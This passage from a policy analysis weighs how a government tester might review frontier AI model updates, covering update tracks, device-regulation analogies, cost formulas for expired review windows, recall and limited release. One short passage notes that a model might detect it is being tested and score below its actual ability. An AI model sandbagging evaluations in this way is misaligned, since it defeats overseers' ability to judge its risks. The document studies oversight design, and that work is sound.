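If the threshold is 20 percent and each update is compared with the last fully tested version, the fourth update goes to full review because it scores 21 percent higher. It then becomes the new baseline, and the eighth update triggers the next full review. The tenth update scores 10 percent higher than the eighth, which has been fully tested.

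A larger threshold is also easier to measure. If Kestrel completes about 40 percent of 1,000 separate tasks, chance alone would make two equally capable versions differ by up to 43 tasks in 95 percent of comparisons. A 5 percent rise is only 20 tasks, so chance could trigger or prevent a review. A 20 percent rise is 80 tasks, which chance would rarely produce. Running both versions several times on the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty further.

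Under the rules behind the 60-day deemed grant, the FCC measures height increases on existing towers from a permanent baseline, which is the structure's original size, including any changes approved before Congress passed the law in 2012. For a pole beside a public road, an increase counts as substantial if it exceeds 10 percent or ten feet, whichever is greater. A pole that stood 120 feet high when the law passed can reach 132 feet through qualifying changes, however many applications the company files. If the FCC measured each increase from the previous height, three applications could bring the pole to nearly 160 feet.

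A permanent limit makes sense for a pole because people nearby care about its total height. It would work less well for AI, because once a model passed the limit based on its original score, every later update would need a full review, even one that changed nothing dangerous. A baseline that moves only after a full review avoids this. The law should still set a separate, absolute level for especially dangerous abilities, because a model could reach that level even if its score rose by much less than 20 percent.

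### Devices with long family trees

Under Section 510(k), a new device can later serve as the predicate for another, so a device may differ greatly from the first in its chain. The best-known example is a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, which the FDA cleared without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after too many patients needed another operation. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the hip's predicates back through 95 devices over more than five decades.

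A single failure doesn't show that chains are generally dangerous, but *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) provides broader evidence. It found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious type of recall had about six times the risk of such a recall themselves. Part of this may reflect the kind of product, since a new heart pump will usually have an older heart pump as its predicate, and both are riskier than a bandage. The studies cover ordinary 510(k) clearances, which allow comparisons with other companies' devices, so they can't show whether the 30-day track for a company's own changes has worse results.

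The FDA has a partial remedy for small changes that add up between clearances. Device makers can make some minor changes without an application, but when they next apply for a Special 510(k), the FDA also asks them to list the changes they have made since the last clearance. A reviewer can then compare the whole device with the last version the FDA cleared. AI developers should have to keep the same kind of list, with test results for every version they release.

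### A three-track scheme for AI

A law that requires developers to wait for a government review could combine these parts. Under the current voluntary order, the scheme could only guide the developer and the tester.

| Track | Updates | Wait before release |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Changes within a plan the tester has already accepted, and urgent safeguard repairs | None |
| Short review | New tools, further training or changed safeguards, if an established test can check the risk | 10 days |
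| Full review | New pre-training runs, first release of a model's weights, changes without an established test, and scores 20% above the last fully tested version in any risk area | 30 days |

The developer would propose a track, and the tester would have two days to disagree. The tester could still move an update to a longer review after that if the results were worrying, but would have to give reasons. Time already spent would count toward the longer window, as it does at the FDA. If Kestrel's developer submitted a new tool on May 1 and the testers moved it to full review on May 8, the window would end on May 30. The clock should restart only if the developer had left out something important about the change.

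A developer could release an urgent repair immediately but would have to supply the test results within, say, five days. This exception should cover only changes that strengthen safeguards. Otherwise developers could release new abilities before review by bundling them with repairs.

Suppose Kestrel's developer makes 52 updates in a year. Forty need only a notice, ten need a short review and two need a full one. A short review takes a team five days and a full review takes 30. If the testers also spend five days checking each of four randomly chosen notices, the year's work would take 130 team-days. Full reviews for all 52 updates would take 1,560. Five developers with the same pattern would need fewer than two teams for their updates, in addition to the teams for new models.

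The saving depends on these invented proportions, and the real ones would probably be less favorable in the early years. The short track requires established tests, and AI testing has few compared with medical engineering. Until testers had more, many updates would need full review, and developers would complain, with some justification, that they could seldom use the short track.

Developers would also have an incentive to stay just below the 20 percent threshold, which is another reason to keep the test questions secret. Even with secret questions, developers could improve abilities that the tests don't measure, and a model might detect that it is being tested and score below its actual ability. Random checks would make both problems harder to hide.

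A tester short of time has a reason to accept the developer's choice of track, because moving an update to full review means writing an explanation and finding a team for 30 days. Patent examiners face a similar imbalance between granting and refusing a patent. Requiring a short written reason for accepting the lighter track too would reduce this imbalance. The tester could also publish how often it moves updates to full review. A rate near zero might mean that developers choose well or that nobody is checking, and the random checks would help show which.

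Updates to open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can make them. The developer can't report changes made by strangers, and the tester can't delay them. During the full review before the weights are released, testers should therefore try to make the model more dangerous through cheap fine-tuning.

The scheme also reviews one model at a time. De Mooy points out that dangerous abilities increasingly come from models working together and sharing tools and data. An update that makes Kestrel better at instructing other models might barely affect its own cyber score, yet let a group of them complete an attack that none could complete alone. She wants reviews to cover the whole system and to hold whoever assembles it responsible. The tester could start by repeating a few of Kestrel's tests with the models and tools that customers most often combine with it. Those combinations can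 change even when the developer releases no update.

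## Choosing what happens when time runs out

Some reviews will be unfinished when their window ends, however well a law sorts models and updates into tracks. Congress has to weigh the harm that a few more days of testing might prevent against the burden of a delay that often proves unnecessary.

### Comparing the two errors

Release at expiry costs less than waiting when:

p × H < d × c

Here p is the chance that finishing the review would have prevented a harm, H is the size of that harm, d is the number of extra days the testers need, and c is the cost of one day's delay.

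Suppose a day's delay costs $10 million and the testers need 15 more days, so waiting costs $150 million. If the possible harm is $10 billion, release and waiting have the same expected cost when p is 1.5 percent. At 1 percent, release has an expected cost of $100 million and is the better choice, but at 2 percent its expected cost rises to $200 million and waiting is better. For Kestrel, whose testers need ten more days, the break-even point is 1 percent.

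It is easy to overestimate p, because it is much smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the remaining tests would reveal a serious problem, a 50 percent chance that anyone would act on the finding, and a 30 percent chance that somebody would otherwise have used the model to cause the harm. Multiplying these gives a p of 1.5 percent. If the government could block the release, the chance that anyone would act on the finding might rise to nearly 100 percent, which would nearly double p. Waiting for a tester that can only advise is therefore worth less than waiting for one whose findings bind the developer. The chance that somebody would have used the model to cause the harm is lower if a rival model with the same abilities is already on sale, since an attacker could use that one instead.

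The harm from delay is also hard to measure. A developer's lost sales overstate it, because some customers will buy from a competitor instead. But lost sales also leave out harm to customers, such as a bank whose software stays exposed while it waits to use the model to find flaws.

Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that the timing of a law determines who gains and who loses from it, and the same is true of an expiry rule. Delay mostly hurts the developer and its customers, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. A developer that chose its own release date would therefore tend to accept a higher p than the public would.

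### How the rule changes the number of late reviews

The formula applies to a review that is already late, but the expiry rule can also affect how many reviews run late. In the queueing example, five teams would leave about 16 of 37 models unfinished after 30 days. If a rule that withheld release led developers to supply better access, and that cut the number to ten, waiting would cost $1.5 billion a year. The break-even value of p, above which withholding costs less than releasing 16 models at expiry, would fall to 0.94 percent. But testers who no longer faced a release date might also slow down. If the average overrun grew from 15 days to 25, waiting would cost $2.5 billion and the break-even value would rise to about 1.6 percent.

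Nobody has measured either effect for AI testing. Most research on how agencies respond to deadlines concerns regulations, which can take years to write, so it is only a rough guide to a 30-day test. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines speed agencies up modestly. By their figures, as quoted in Wu (2025), *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, deadlines saved about 100 days on average, but agencies finished an average of 386 days late.

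Agencies gain some of that speed by doing less of their other work. Gersen and O'Connell argue that when resources are limited, agencies shift them from tasks without deadlines to tasks with deadlines. To finish Kestrel on time, CAISI might stop examining foreign models or checking models already on the market. Deadlines were also associated with greater use of interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. They also made lawsuits against agencies more likely to go ahead and to succeed, which gives whoever can sue more influence over what an agency does first. Under an AI law, the developer would usually be the one able to sue.

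Political control matters too. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* treats the timing of rules as a management problem in which agency capacity and political feasibility limit officials. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws from 1995 to 2014, predicted that deadlines would work better when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. From January, a Democratic Congress would set deadlines for agencies under a Republican president.

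### Who the default hurts

Congress sometimes attaches a penalty to a missed deadline, which lawyers call a hammer. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* concludes that a hammer usually makes lawsuits unnecessary because it spurs the agency to act. One transport law withheld part of certain offices' budgets until they issued a rule. This would be a bad way to hurry CAISI, because if it were late for lack of staff, a budget cut would leave it with even fewer. Wu argues that penalties work best when an agency has the resources but may be shirking. Officials who lack the resources may look for excuses instead. The Fish and Wildlife Service once asked Congress to cap its funding, so that it could point to the cap when people sued over deadlines it couldn't meet.

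Other statutory hammers put the burden on industry if the agency misses its deadline. *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) compares two parts of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform. Strict mortgage standards would take effect automatically if the new consumer agency wrote no rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied large amounts of data to help shape more workable rules, and nobody sued over the result. For debit-card fees, Congress set no default figure. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, perhaps because it feared the banks would sue. Lawsuits over that cap were still going on in 2026.

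Two cases are weak evidence, and Lipton is arguing for wider use of hammers, but the reasoning applies to a review window. If Kestrel must stay in the laboratory until the tests are done, its developer has a strong reason to fix a broken connection the same afternoon. Under default release, the developer can fix it the next week and still launch on March 31. The comparison fails when the delay comes from a staff shortage at CAISI, such as too few biologists, because the developer can't fix that by cooperating.

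### Hosted models and published weights

So far the formula has also assumed that a release is permanent. That is roughly true of an open-weight model, but a developer can switch off a hosted model because it runs on servers the developer controls.

Anthropic received an export control letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Worldwide access to Fable 5 was back by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

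Suppose that misuse of a dangerous model would be spread evenly over the first 150 days after release, and that testers finish on day 15. If the developer then withdraws a hosted model immediately, only a tenth of the misuse will have happened. The expected cost of release falls from $150 million to $15 million, and the break-even p rises from 1.5 percent to 15 percent. For published weights, the break-even p stays at 1.5 percent because people keep their copies.

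The advantage of hosting disappears if the testers drop the review at launch, or if nobody can order the withdrawal. It also shrinks when the harm can continue after access ends. Someone who saved working laboratory instructions on April 2 still has them after the model goes offline. Thieves may also copy the weights, so a hosted model with poor security can end up as an open one. Khan notes that once weights are out, the developer can't observe incidents, so the evidence for a later warning may be missing.

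A statute could let developers host a model once the review window expires but require them to withhold the weights until the review ends. The delay would then mostly affect people who need their own copy, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server. It would also hurt a university laboratory that can't host its model for the public more than it would hurt a large company.

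### An extension or a senior official

The smallest change to automatic release is to let the agency extend a review once if it gives written reasons, which Gottheimer's bill and Khan's commentary both suggest in some form. The developer would have to wait the extra days. An agency could abuse this by extending every review with boilerplate reasons, turning a 30-day window into a 60-day one.

Limiting the permitted reasons for an extension would help, but if they exclude a heavy workload, models that arrive in a busy month will be released untested. Courts have faced the same problem with agency deadlines, and Wu cites a ruling that allowed more time when compliance was technologically impossible or would seriously endanger other essential programs. An AI law could use both grounds and require the tester to name the unfinished tests. Congress would also need a rule for reviews that are still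 incomplete when the extension ends.

Alternatively, the unfinished review could go to a named senior official, such as the deputy commerce secretary, who would have three days to sign either a release or a short hold. The developer bears the losses from those days and from any hold. The official would be blamed far more for a disaster than for a delay, so a cautious one might sign holds almost automatically.

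The risk of lobbying counts against this procedure. A well-connected company might abuse it through last-minute appeals like those that preceded the postponed signing in May, and a less favored company could have its model held for no technical reason. Published reasons would make both abuses easier to spot. An official can also let three days pass without signing anything, so the law still needs a default outcome.

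### Release to vetted users

When the review window expires, the developer could release the model to a limited group of organizations while testing continues. If this restricted release provided 20 percent of the value of a full release and carried 10 percent of the risk, fifteen days of it would cost $120 million in lost benefits plus a tenth of p × H.

| p | Full release | Limited release | No release |
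|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $130 million | $150 million |
| 2% | $200 million | $140 million | $150 million |
| 4% | $400 million | $160 million | $150 million |

With these numbers, limited release is the best choice when p is between about 1.3 and 3 percent. Outside that range, one of the simpler rules does better. The range would be wider if vetted users provided more of the benefit, as they might for a cyber model that goes first to banks and software companies.

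The delay harms those left without early access, and choosing who gets it creates room for favoritism. De Mooy says roughly 100 organizations have early access under the current arrangements, and objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. She calls this industrial policy without accountability and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lose out. A developer could also abuse the list by having its largest customers vetted first and never having its rivals' customers vetted.

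The limit could apply to functions instead of users. Under a 1990 food-labeling law, the FDA's proposed rules would become final if it missed its deadline. Similarly, Kestrel's testers might submit draft conditions by day 20, which would bind the developer if the window expired, until the review ended. Kestrel could then launch on March 31 with its biological tools switched off for ten days. Testers would be tempted to draft very harsh conditions in case they ran out of time, so the conditions should cover only the unfinished tests.

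### Another evaluator or a court

If the government's testers can't finish in time, a substitute might be able to complete the testing. The developer would pay for the handover and probably the substitute's fee, and the public would be exposed to the risk of a weaker test. Handing over a half-tested model on day 30 would waste much of the work, so the government's testers should bring in the substitute around day 15 if they expect to run late.

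Developers could abuse this option by choosing a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Anthropic would also require outsiders with access to an unguarded model to protect it properly, since each is another possible source of a leak. Khan doubts that a private market is the right source of spare capacity. She thinks government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, since they would have only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

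Another approach lets the developer release the model when the review window expires unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. The government then has to gather evidence and argue its case, and the public bears the risk until the judge rules. This protects developers well from officials who are merely slow, but the less testing the government has done, the weaker its case will be.

Anthropic's proposal partly addresses what happens when time runs out. If a catastrophic risk is imminent, the agency could impose a provisional restriction that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it, or the courts could fast-track a lawsuit. The agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own estimate of the risk. Rushing the evaluator is a listed violation, however, so an unfinished test could itself be grounds for a lawsuit.

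An agency could abuse the provisional restriction by imposing it whenever a review ran late and renewing it under a new name. Companies could look for a sympathetic judge, as Lipton accuses trade associations of doing when they challenge regulations. Sending every case to one named court would stop companies from doing this.

### Release with a power of recall

A recall power lets the developer launch on time and lets the government act on a late finding. It shifts the burden of delay from the developer to the public, which is exposed to the model while tests continue, and to customers, who may lose the model after building it into their work. A recall in week three can therefore disrupt customers more than a later launch would have.

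The June shutdown also suggests how a government could misuse the power. The letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by cutting off every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic wrote that it did not give specific details of the security concern. The government may have had a good reason, but a company that receives a letter without those details can't tell a good reason from political pressure and doesn't know what to fix.

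A recall statute could require written reasons within two days and let a recall order lapse after two weeks unless a court extended it. It could also let existing customers keep the functions that the finding doesn't affect.

### The case for automatic release

A developer that has met all its obligations is not to blame if the window expires before testing is finished. If the testers are late because Congress gave them too little money, withholding release penalizes the company for a shortage it can't correct, while the officials who could correct it lose nothing. Automatic release puts the pressure on those officials and, as De Mooy argues, forces anyone who wants to restrict a model to do so openly.

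Delay can also leave people less safe. Defenders may need a new model to find flaws before attackers do. If a foreign company has already published a comparable model, holding back the American one prevents very little harm and still costs $10 million a day under the invented numbers.

This argument is convincing for a hosted model that testers keep examining after launch. But it depends on the government responding to an embarrassing failure by hiring more testers, and CAISI's current budget is a reason to doubt that it would.

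### The case for withholding release

The cost of a short delay is limited, but the harm from a dangerous model may not be. If H were $1 trillion, a plausible order of magnitude for a severe pandemic, waiting 15 days would be worthwhile at any p above 0.015 percent, or about 1 in 6,700. No tester with half its biological work unfinished could show that p was lower than that. Money can also compensate a developer for launching two weeks late, but it can't compensate people who have died.

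Withholding would also keep protecting the public in the months when the tester is busiest. The case is strongest for published weights.

The case for withholding approval gets weaker as the delay grows. With H at $10 billion, a 300-day wait would cost $3 billion, and p would have to exceed 30 percent to justify it. Supporters of withholding therefore need some limit on the delay, such as a court that can order the tester to finish.

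Both sides have reason to want fewer late reviews. The six testing teams in the queueing example would cost about $16 million a year, less than the cost of delaying a single model by two days at the rate assumed here.
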